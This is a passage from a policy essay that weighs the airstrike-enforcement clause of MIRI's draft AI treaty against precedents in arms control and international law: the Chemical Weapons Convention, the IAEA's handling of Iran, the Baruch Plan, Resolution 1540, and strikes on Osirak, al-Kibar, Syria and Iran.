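The MIRI draft of November 2025 departs from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) on inspections by requiring consensus. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and the council's other important decisions need a two-thirds majority. According to a legal commentary that Trapp cites, the CWC's negotiators chose voting because suspected violations call for quick decisions, which a consensus rule would let members block.

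Trapp finds the CWC vague about who decides whether a member has broken the rules, which gives some support to MIRI's approach. Some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the council has the power to decide. A government that reaches its own verdict can use it to demand clarification or an inspection, but the convention does not authorize it to attack.

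In Trapp's account, the OPCW handled early lapses well, with informal questions, technical help and deadlines. But after the use of sarin and chlorine in the Syrian war and the poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, rival powers split the organization's governing bodies, and members fought over whether its inspectors should say who was responsible. Yudkowsky's defenders could fairly cite this as a warning about treaties that leave the use of force to others. An AI agreement would be under the greatest strain in a dispute between major powers, which is also when the CWC's procedures worked worst.

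### Sanctions and the case of Iran

Once a case reaches the Security Council, the UN Charter allows two kinds of coercion. Gabriel Oosthuizen and Elizabeth Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing paper for the London institute Chatham House, that the council first determines that a threat to peace exists. Under Article 41, it can then order measures short of armed force, such as economic sanctions. If those would be inadequate or have proved so, Article 42 lets it use force. The Charter's plan for states to put troops at the council's disposal was never put into practice, so the council instead authorizes member states to act, as it has many times.

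The Security Council can authorize force without first trying sanctions if it judges that sanctions would fail. On paper, an AI treaty could therefore rely on the council even when time is short. In practice, the five permanent members would each have to agree or abstain while a training run was already under way.

Iran's case shows how long the process can take. The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. After Iran accepted restrictions on its program in the 2015 nuclear deal, the council passed a resolution asking the IAEA to confirm that Iran had taken a list of agreed steps (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Acting under Article 41, the council also set out how its earlier sanctions would end once it had that confirmation. Under MIRI's Article XII, ending a Protective Action also depends on verified conduct.

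The settlement did not last. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance (summarized in UK government 2025). The Board cited Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, which requires a report to the Security Council, but did not send one at once. In a 2026 resolution, the IAEA regretted that Iran had failed to remedy the breach over the previous twelve months (IAEA 2026). The Board referred the case on September 9, 2026, its first referral of Iran in twenty years, as Blaise Gauquelin and Julia Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

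About fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral. In that time, a cluster of 20,000 H100s could have completed nearly 400 prohibited training runs, one after another.

Al-Monitor (2026) reported that 23 countries voted for the referral and eight abstained, while Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Russia and China could not stop the Board from reporting Iran, but either can veto any action the Security Council might take next. The resolution also backed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). By then the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for more than six months, and the agency's process still had not authorized any attack.

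The fighting also disrupted the inspections. Gauquelin and Zappei write that the agency has had no access to key Iranian facilities since Israel, joined by the United States, attacked the country. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported the argument that Iran could not admit inspectors while the war continued. An AI treaty would face the same problem, because a country that has lost one data center to an airstrike may refuse to show inspectors the others.

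Sanctions are not necessarily gentler than force, although they come before it in the Charter and in MIRI's draft. The Charter separates measures by whether they use armed force, which is a poor guide to how many people each would harm. A broad trade embargo can deprive a whole population of income, food and medicine, and most of those people had no part in the violation. Yudkowsky acknowledges this harm in his remark about starving families. An airstrike on an isolated data center could kill fewer people than a long embargo if it did not start a war.

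Someone who calls the strike clause extreme because innocent people would die therefore has to consider the sanctions too. The comparison depends on which sanctions a coalition chose. A ban on selling AI chips would do little damage to food supplies and would directly limit what the target could build. But it would work slowly against a country with large stocks of chips, which would keep running for years. A coalition in a hurry would be tempted to use wider sanctions, which harm everyone, or to move straight to force.

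### The Baruch Plan

The closest official precedent for MIRI's proposal predates both treaties. In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, then the only ones in the world, in return for an international system of control. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman as negotiator, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and license all others. It would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

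In the speech, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He listed five offenses: possessing a bomb, possessing material suitable for one, seizing the authority's plants, deliberately interfering with its work, and operating a dangerous project without a license. A country could therefore commit an offense well before it had a weapon, much as having an undeclared cluster would break the MIRI agreement.

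Baruch argued that no veto should protect violators. A country that seized an atomic plant might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving too little time to argue about a response. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. MIRI's draft treaty exempts time-sensitive cases from the usual order of measures for the same reason, although the time available may be hours instead of months.

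Baruch did not say in the speech what the punishment would be, only that the treaty should fix penalties as serious as the nations wished. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Leneice Wu, 1972), a Congressional Research Service study for the US House of Representatives, his plan grew out of a report by an American board of consultants under David Lilienthal. But the board had expected that a violation would probably lead to war.

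In 1946 an adviser to the US government who helped draft that report imagined a country called Ruritania, whose ruler breaks the international agreement by expelling the inspectors and seizing an atomic plant. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile the other members, unable to learn what had happened to their inspectors, would go to war with conventional weapons, and their planes would attack the plant first.

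The consultants nonetheless left enforcement out of their report because they considered it a political question. When Baruch proposed adding penalties, Lilienthal's group and the committee above it unanimously opposed him, apparently because they thought the idea was politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal granted that without penalties the plan could only give warning, but he and his colleagues argued that absolute security was unattainable. Among military leaders, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz supported them. Truman sided with Baruch.

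A year earlier, the United States had insisted on the veto in the Security Council because it would not let others send American forces into an unknown future war. Now it asked all five permanent members to give up the veto in this one area. The United States argued that the principle of great-power agreement would survive because countries would join the atomic treaty freely. That argument applies only to countries that sign, so it doesn't justify imposing the same penalties on a country that refuses.

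Article 51 of the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." A later American memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" more broadly, to include some of the steps that lead up to one. MIRI's Article XII takes a similar approach by describing strikes on AI development as self-defense.

The UN commission adopted part of this idea on December 30, 1946, when it approved a report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Peter Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (*New York Herald Tribune*, 1946), the report recommended a treaty without a veto over punishment and stated that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defense. This is the best evidence for the claim that Yudkowsky's proposal follows an existing logic of arms control. Ten governments, including four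 of the five permanent members of the Security Council, accepted that a breach of a technology treaty might justify force before anyone had used the weapon. However, the report was only a recommendation, and nobody ever signed the treaty it proposed.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the plan undermined the Security Council and contradicted the Charter. He agreed that the inspectors' agency could take some decisions by majority vote, but he wanted to keep the veto for sanctions. A New Zealand parliamentary paper contains treaty language under which no government could have obstructed an inspection, and none could have blocked a punishment once the treaty had defined the crime and the penalty. MIRI's draft would give the leading powers a veto over inspections, a power Gromyko was ready to limit.

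Other delegates had doubts too. Time reported that they received Baruch's speech warmly and then criticized the veto clause in private as "unrealistic."

The two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first. The Soviet counterproposal, which the American diplomat Smith (1946) relayed to Washington by telegram, would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed the existing ones. The United States would not give up its bombs until the control system was working, and Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" before it was sure others could not arm. Soviet negotiators asked what assurance they had that the Americans would ever give up their bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the six months after the speech, and the plan had no prospect of adoption by early 1947. The commission admitted a stalemate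 in 1948. By the time the talks ended in November 1949, the Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic device.

The punishment clause alone does not explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Soviet records in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu suggests that progress on the Soviet bomb may have hardened their position. A milder plan might also have failed. Still, the clause gave Moscow a principled reason to refuse, and the United States was asking its main rival to agree in advance to be punished for violations when only the United States had the bomb.

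An AI treaty between the United States and China would start from a more even position, since both countries have large stocks of chips and both would have to give something up. But to every other country, the treaty would look much as Baruch's plan looked to the Soviet Union.

The Baruch Plan helps Yudkowsky answer the charge that only fringe figures propose this kind of enforcement. Truman approved the plan's enforcement terms, and members of a Senate committee appeared to welcome them two days before Baruch presented it. But Baruch wanted punishment decided by a Security Council vote that no single power could block. MIRI's draft treaty lets each party decide for itself, which is a bigger departure from the UN Charter. An official could therefore have supported the Baruch Plan in full and still rejected Article XII of MIRI's draft.

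### Countries that never joined

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it. All four are generally believed to have nuclear weapons. The IAEA's procedure is of little use against the first three, because the agency can only judge whether a state has followed the safeguards agreement it accepted, and those three never agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The treaty also gives its members no right to attack them.

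North Korea did promise not to build nuclear weapons. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance in 1993, while it was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it later left the treaty and tested nuclear weapons. The exit conditions in Article XV of MIRI's proposed AI treaty are meant for a state like this.

The UN Security Council can bind countries that have not joined a treaty, because every UN member must carry out its decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It used this power to adopt *Resolution 1540* (2004), out of concern that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution applies to all states, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It forbids states to help non-state actors get these weapons and requires states to outlaw such activity, secure dangerous materials and control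 exports.

Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst call the resolution "legislative" because it sets general rules instead of responding to a particular crisis. The council had done this only once before, after September 11, 2001. The United States and the United Kingdom discussed the first drafts, then brought in the other three permanent members, and only then showed a text to the rest of the council. India complained that the council was both writing the rules and monitoring compliance, and asked who would "monitor the monitors." Countries outside MIRI's two-member Executive Council could ask the same question.

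A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 could achieve much of what MIRI wants. The UN Security Council could require every country, whether or not it had joined an AI treaty, to forbid unlicensed training runs on its territory and to control chip exports. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as broad enough to include ordinary companies, which build most of the largest AI models.

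A government's own project would be harder to reach this way. Resolution 1540's main prohibitions concern non-state actors, and the resolution states that it does not alter states' rights and obligations under existing weapons treaties. It did not order any country outside the NPT to disarm.

The resolution, one of the broadest nonproliferation rules ever adopted, also did not authorize force, including against outsiders. Pakistan worried that a Chapter VII resolution with a phrase like "combat by all means" could become a pretext for coercion. The British delegate replied that any enforcement action would need a new council decision, and Germany said that the resolution did not provide for unilateral enforcement.

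### The argument over striking non-parties

Within days of the TIME essay, one critic pointed out online that Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country that built a large enough cluster, whether or not it had signed the treaty, and concluded that this was "not a treaty enforcement mechanism." Another wrote that states rarely start wars even over violations by members, so a strike on a non-member would be a breach of sovereignty with almost no precedent in arms control.

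A defender of military enforcement replied by suggesting that if a country refused to join the Biological Weapons Convention and openly built biological weapons, the members would respond, perhaps eventually with force. He also expected that once the great powers had agreed on an AI ban, most small countries would shut down a rogue data center. If they did not, he expected diplomacy and sanctions before any use of force.

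The example shows that many people would find such a response understandable, but not that the convention would authorize it. The convention has no procedure for airstrikes, or even an agreed system of verification. Governments that attacked would have to rely on a Security Council decision or their own claim of self-defense, as they would without the convention.

Yudkowsky conceded that a declared intent to strike a non-signatory is "extraordinary." He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, but in that case a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attacked a member.

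He defended the declaration on other grounds. If several nuclear powers believed that a large training run might kill everyone, they would not let Russia build the necessary cluster, even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. The worst outcome would then be for Russia to expect them to back down. He therefore thought the allies should announce well in advance what they would do, even if they were mistaken about the danger from AI, because the risk of miscalculation comes from what each side believes. This is a reasonable argument for clarity once governments have decided to use force, but it doesn't address whether they should use it.

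The concession also weakens the comparison Yudkowsky and his defenders had drawn with ordinary law. A citizen imprisoned for breaking the law lives under a government that claims authority over everyone in its territory. Among states, the Security Council comes closest to having such authority, and it can make rules for countries that never agreed to them, as it did in Resolution 1540. But Yudkowsky's example of a holdout was Russia, which could veto any resolution against itself.

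## The record of military strikes on weapons programs

No arms-control treaty gives its members a right to bomb a violator, but governments have bombed other countries' weapons programs. The most famous case, which Yudkowsky cited, is Israel's 1981 attack on a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Supporters of the attack say that one short raid kept Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear weapon, but several scholars who have studied it think it made him more determined to get one.

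### The reactor at Osirak

Iraq received its first reactor from the Soviet Union in 1968 and signed the NPT a year later. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq's government began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, because it feared that Israel had them. It later asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor that was much less efficient at making plutonium.

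As an NPT member, Iraq had accepted international safeguards. IAEA inspectors would visit every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably watch the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site permanently and filed daily reports.

Israel's leaders did not trust these arrangements, and Saddam Hussein had given them reasons not to. In September 1975, as vice president, he said publicly that buying the reactors was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon." Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty.

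Israel first tried to stop the project by other means. Its diplomats asked France, Italy and the United States for help but got no assurances. In April 1979 its agents used explosives to damage the reactor cores at a French plant, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iranian jets damaged the site in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but technicians repaired it.

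The Israeli government was divided. The head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, thought Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material for a bomb, and wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution. Prime Minister Menachem Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. In October 1980 the cabinet voted ten to six to attack.

Begin also argued that Israel had to strike before the reactor started up, since bombing it later could spread lethal radiation as far as Baghdad. An analyst at the US Congressional Research Service found it very unlikely that lethal radiation would reach the city. But anyone planning to bomb a data center would face similar pressure to act early.

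### The raid and Resolution 487

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen bombs on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and at least eight hit the dome. The attack took less than two minutes, and all the Israeli pilots returned. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer in his twenties, Damien Chaussepied. Israel told the United Nations that it had chosen a Sunday so that foreign workers would be away, but hundreds of them were at the plant. Israel later agreed to pay restitution to Chaussepied's family.

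Israel called the raid self-defense, but the UN Security Council's record of *Resolution 487 (1981)* shows that all fifteen members, including the United States, voted to condemn it on June 19. In the resolution, the council called the attack a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations" and "a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime." It told Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future, and asked it to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The council also recognized Iraq's right to a nuclear program and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

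The IAEA's director general had told the United Nations that inspections at the Iraqi site revealed no breach. The agency's general conference suspended technical assistance to Israel, but a proposal to expel the country failed.

Israel faced few consequences for its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The United States voted for the UN Security Council resolution condemning the attack, but it blocked any punishment by the council and only delayed the delivery of four fighter jets to Israel for about two months. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government announced that it would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and called the raid a precedent for every future Israeli government.

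### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

Ten years later, when a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Many people credited Israel. Dick Cheney, the US secretary of defense during that war, thanked the Israelis for making his job easier. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as fifteen years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, thought the raid only set Iraq back, but by enough to leave it without a bomb when the war came, after which sanctions and inspections kept it from ever getting one.

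Reiter thinks that the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb in any case. The CIA estimated that it could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, while Iraq estimated 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. French technicians expected to have the reactor running by the end of 1981, about nine years before the Gulf War began in January 1991. In that time, it could have made enough plutonium for one bomb at the CIA's rate, three at Iraq's rate and seven at the French rate. The Congressional Research Service thought that making enough for one warhead would probably take ten to thirty years.

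On most of these figures, an unmonitored reactor could have made enough plutonium for a bomb before the war. So Reiter's argument depends heavily on the inspectors and on France's control of the fuel. To divert enough plutonium for one weapon, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times, in front of foreign technicians. The reactor would also have used more fuel than normal research required, so France would have noticed and stopped the deliveries Iraq needed to continue. France was also planning to switch Iraq to a new fuel that was less useful for making plutonium.

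Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that the safeguards could fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for months in 1980, saying that the Iranian bombing had made the building unsafe, and it could have blinded the cameras by ordering a wartime blackout. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed during those months and still had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. This is good evidence about 1980, but weaker evidence about what Saddam would have risked later, with a working reactor and close to having a bomb.

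Reiter also argues that after the raid, Saddam put more resources into the nuclear program and hid it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, told CNN in 2003 that the program had grown from 400 specialists and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza is not an ideal witness, since Reiter shows that he changed his account of whether Iraq could have fooled the inspectors. But the Duelfer Report, based on the American search of Iraq after the 2003 invasion, also concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

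In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) goes further than Reiter, arguing from Iraqi sources that became available after the invasion that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a National Interest article that summarizes her findings, describes earlier political support for a weapon as "inconsistent at best." In her view, Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how, which it could have used if it ever got a better reactor free of inspections. The raid made Iraq determined to build a weapon, and ten years later it was on the threshold of being able to do so.

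She also concedes to the raid's defenders that without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, a harder and slower route than plutonium. The attack therefore made Iraq try harder but also made the work more difficult. Which effect mattered more depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, and nobody can know that. He was at war with Iran, whose revolution had already increased his interest in a bomb, so he might have started a secret program even if Israel had not attacked.

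Iraq came closest to a bomb through the program it built after Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. The 1991 war interrupted that program, but the popular account still credits the raid with stopping Iraq from getting the bomb. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, Iraq might have built one, and the raid might now be remembered as the cause.

### What Osirak is a precedent for

Someone defending strikes on data centers would understandably cite Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. The reactor was unfinished and had harmed nobody. Israel struck a single facility to prevent a danger it expected years later, and the raid did not start a wider war. Opinion of the raid also improved over time. In 2005 former president Bill Clinton called it "a really good thing," although the United States had voted to condemn it.

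Israel's attack, though, was almost the opposite of the treaty enforcement Yudkowsky proposes. Israel had never joined the NPT. It attacked a member in which inspectors had reported no violation, and the Security Council treated the attack as harmful to the treaty. An online commenter who thought Israel had been right to attack made this objection within days of the TIME essay. He added that countries had feared the spread of nuclear weapons for decades without ever signing an agreement to bomb anyone who seemed to be building a reactor.

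Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, seem to have seen the problem, since they do not mention Osirak among their precedents for Article XII. They cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, sanctions on Iran, the June 2025 airstrikes on Iran, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel.

### Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Syria

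The 1998 bombing of Iraq comes closest to enforcing an agreed rule. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and created a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to supervise this. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in December 1998, in Operation Desert Fox. They argued that Iraq's breach had revived the council's earlier permission to use force. Russia and China, which could have vetoed a new resolution, rejected that reading.

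Iraq had a clear duty to disarm, inspectors had reported a breach, and the attackers could at least claim the council's authority. But the inspectors left before the bombing and did not return for four years, so the outside world knew less about Iraq than before. American investigators who later searched the country concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, which meant that much of what the bombing was supposed to weaken had not existed for seven years.

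The best example of a strike that worked is Israel's air attack of September 6, 2007, which destroyed a reactor under construction at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern Deir ez-Zor region. Syria belonged to the NPT but had hidden the reactor from the IAEA. Israel offered no legal justification and did not admit to the attack until 2018. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and the Security Council did not condemn the raid. Few people now wish that the reactor had been finished, because a civil war began four years later and the Islamic State came to control much of the surrounding region.

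The later attacks on Syria responded to the use of chemical weapons, which makes them poor precedents for bombing an unfinished data center, whose owner has not yet hurt anyone. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A year later it joined Britain and France in striking three sites connected with chemical weapons, after an attack on the town of Douma. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but none of the three governments could claim that the convention authorized a strike. Britain relied on a right of humanitarian intervention, which many states do not accept. The 2017 strike failed as a deterrent, since international investigators later found that Syria's air force had used chlorine at Douma.

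### Iran since June 2025

Iran is an example of a much larger campaign against a much more advanced program. In *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action*, Eisenstadt (2004) had warned that the conditions that let Israel succeed at Osirak would be hard to find in Iran. Iraq had depended on one imported reactor, while Iran could enrich uranium itself at several sites.

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on June 12, 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. American forces bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

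President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the program, but the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a preliminary assessment, which reporters obtained within days, that they had delayed it by a few months. The Pentagon soon afterward estimated a delay of up to two years.

Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn under an agreement with the IAEA, but Iran canceled it in November. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again, and their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump had long insisted the war's purpose was to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides were still exchanging attacks in November, as JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed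 information on nuclear material* (2026) shows.

The physical damage seems to have lasted. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. Judged only by whether it stopped work at a known site, the strike had succeeded for more than a year.

But the most dangerous part of the program was the uranium. Before the 2025 attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. IAEA inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily, but in its report of November 13, 2026, the agency said it still could not verify the uranium's location or condition.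 It also reported growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected.

The UN nuclear agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, and called this "a matter of serious proliferation concern," as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reported. It did not accuse Iran of making a bomb. Seventeen months after the first strikes, the agency could not rule out either that the attackers had prevented an Iranian bomb or that they had persuaded Iran to build one in secret.

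Iran now refuses to let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. The accusation serves Iran's interests, but the Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. The MIRI draft would give governments more reason to worry, because the two countries that receive all the inspection data could also decide to strike. A country that expected to be attacked would assume that inspectors were collecting target coordinates.

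| Strike | Who acted | Claimed authority or reason | Target's status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Self-defense | NPT member, no reported breach | Loss of the reactor, then a larger secret program |
| Iraq, 1998 | US, Britain | Earlier Security Council resolutions | NPT member, in breach of council orders to disarm | No inspections for four years |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | None at the time | NPT member with a hidden reactor | Loss of the reactor, no attempt to rebuild |
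| Syria, 2017 | US | Deterring chemical attacks | Chemical Weapons Convention member | Another chemical attack a year later |
| Syria, 2018 | US, Britain, France | Deterrence; humanitarian intervention (Britain) | Chemical Weapons Convention member | Damage at three sites |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, US | Self-defense | NPT member, in breach of safeguards | Heavy damage, uranium unaccounted for |
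| Iran, from February 2026 | Israel, US | Preventing an Iranian bomb | NPT member, in breach of safeguards | More damage, uranium still unaccounted for in November 2026 |

In every nuclear case in the table, the country attacked had joined the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty and built their weapons without anyone bombing their reactors to stop them. Yudkowsky's proposal to strike a country for staying outside an agreement therefore has even less precedent in this record than his proposal to strike a violator.

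### Strikes that governments rejected

All the countries in the table were much weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. A coalition enforcing an AI treaty might have to consider a strike on a great power. The closest historical case is from the early 1960s, when the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program.

The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked, unilateral attack on its nuclear program. China exploded its first nuclear device the following month.

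The United States did not attack China's nuclear program, even though the program was still small and China could not strike the United States with nuclear weapons. The United States had wanted the Soviet Union as a partner, much as MIRI wants the United States and China to lead its coalition, but the Soviet Union declined. Proposing to bomb a Chinese or American data center today means proposing something that governments found too dangerous even when the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

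Yudkowsky could reply that Johnson's advisers expected to survive a Chinese bomb. They chose to live with another nuclear power rather than start a war. Leaders who believed that a training run would kill everyone would face a different choice, and the episode can't show what they would do. But it does show that fear of a rival's weapon wasn't enough for the United States to attack China, and that governments would have to believe something much worse about AI before striking a large country.

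The United States came closer to attacking North Korea. In the spring of 1994 North Korea began to unload spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that kept inspectors from learning how much plutonium it had already made. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site. Secretary of Defense William Perry believed that the attack would succeed but could start a war in which North Korea would bombard Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter then traveled to Pyongyang, and his visit led to a deal in October, when North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel and new power plants.

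In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer cites that deal as a success for engagement and as evidence that talking to such states works better than isolating them. But the agreement collapsed within a decade, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Supporters of strikes can fairly say that diplomacy gained several years and then failed too.

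### When states attack, and what follows

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another country's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. Their statistical analysis found that a state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had opposing foreign policy interests.

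These conditions describe an enemy, not a treaty violator, since a country can meet all of them without breaking any treaty. That matters for Berger's test of whether a coalition would bomb the same cluster if a different nation had built it. If AI enforcement followed the pattern Fuhrmann and Kreps found, hostile autocracies would risk attack, while friendly democracies with the same hardware would probably get a warning. A treaty can set rules that apply to everyone, but MIRI's Article XII leaves the decision to attack to individual governments, which have followed this pattern in the past.

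Attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which surveys countries that bombed such facilities or considered it. Braut-Hegghammer uses a stricter definition that excludes general wartime bombing and covert sabotage. She found arguably three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear facilities by 2011: the Allied sabotage of a Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942–43 and the attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar.

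*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. The question is hard to answer because there are so few cases, and each requires an estimate of how quickly the program would have advanced without an attack.

In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a country's response to an attack depends on how far its program has advanced. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may not find a supplier willing to help. A country that is partway to making its own nuclear fuel might either give up or rebuild. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and has scientists and officials with a stake in doing so. An attack may then settle an argument inside its government in favor of building the bomb.

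Syria fits this well. Iraq, her main case, fits less well. Its program was young and dependent on foreign suppliers, but by her account the raid made Saddam more determined. Money may explain the difference, because Iraq could afford a large secret program. Iran is the first real test of her claim about advanced states, and nobody outside Iran yet knows the result.

### Would strikes work against AI?

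A large data center is more like Osirak than like Iran's program, because a coalition that controls the supply of chips could stop the owner from replacing destroyed chips. Reiter's account of Iraq suggests that such a coalition might not need to bomb anything, just as France could have ended Iraq's plutonium work by withholding reactor fuel.

Other parts of AI development could survive a strike, as Iran's missing uranium may have. A government can move finished models and better training methods much more easily than 440 kilograms of uranium, and any chips kept elsewhere would escape the attack. A country that responded as Iraq did would spread its remaining chips among smaller sites that are harder to find. The length of the delay to its program would then depend on how many chips it had hidden.

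States have bombed weapons programs often enough that the idea is not new, and some of the attackers were democracies whose leaders remained respectable. But they acted alone or in small groups, usually against existing enemies, and no treaty required the attacks. Yudkowsky and MIRI propose that many states agree to such attacks in advance and apply the same policy to every state, which no group of states has done.

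Strikes to enforce an AI treaty would also have to work better than past strikes on weapons programs. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb since 2006, whereas Yudkowsky believes that nobody would survive a single failure to stop superintelligence. Braut-Hegghammer asks about nuclear programs, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" Yudkowsky's answer for AI is that researchers could use the time to learn how to make such systems safe, but he thinks they might need thirty years or more. Barak estimated that the Osirak raid gained fifteen years, which is the most generous estimate anyone has offered for a single raid.

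## Whether international law would permit the strikes

Governments that bombed other countries' weapons programs usually claimed a legal right, and other governments often rejected the claim. Strikes on data centers would have to satisfy the same rules as those bombings. The main rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined. It forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence.

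Most lawyers treat any bombing of another country's territory as a use of force. The American law professor Anthony D'Amato argued in 1983 that Israel's attack on Osirak fell outside the UN Charter's ban on force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", because the raid took no land and toppled no government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, had rejected a similar argument in 1949, after Britain swept mines from Albanian waters without permission.

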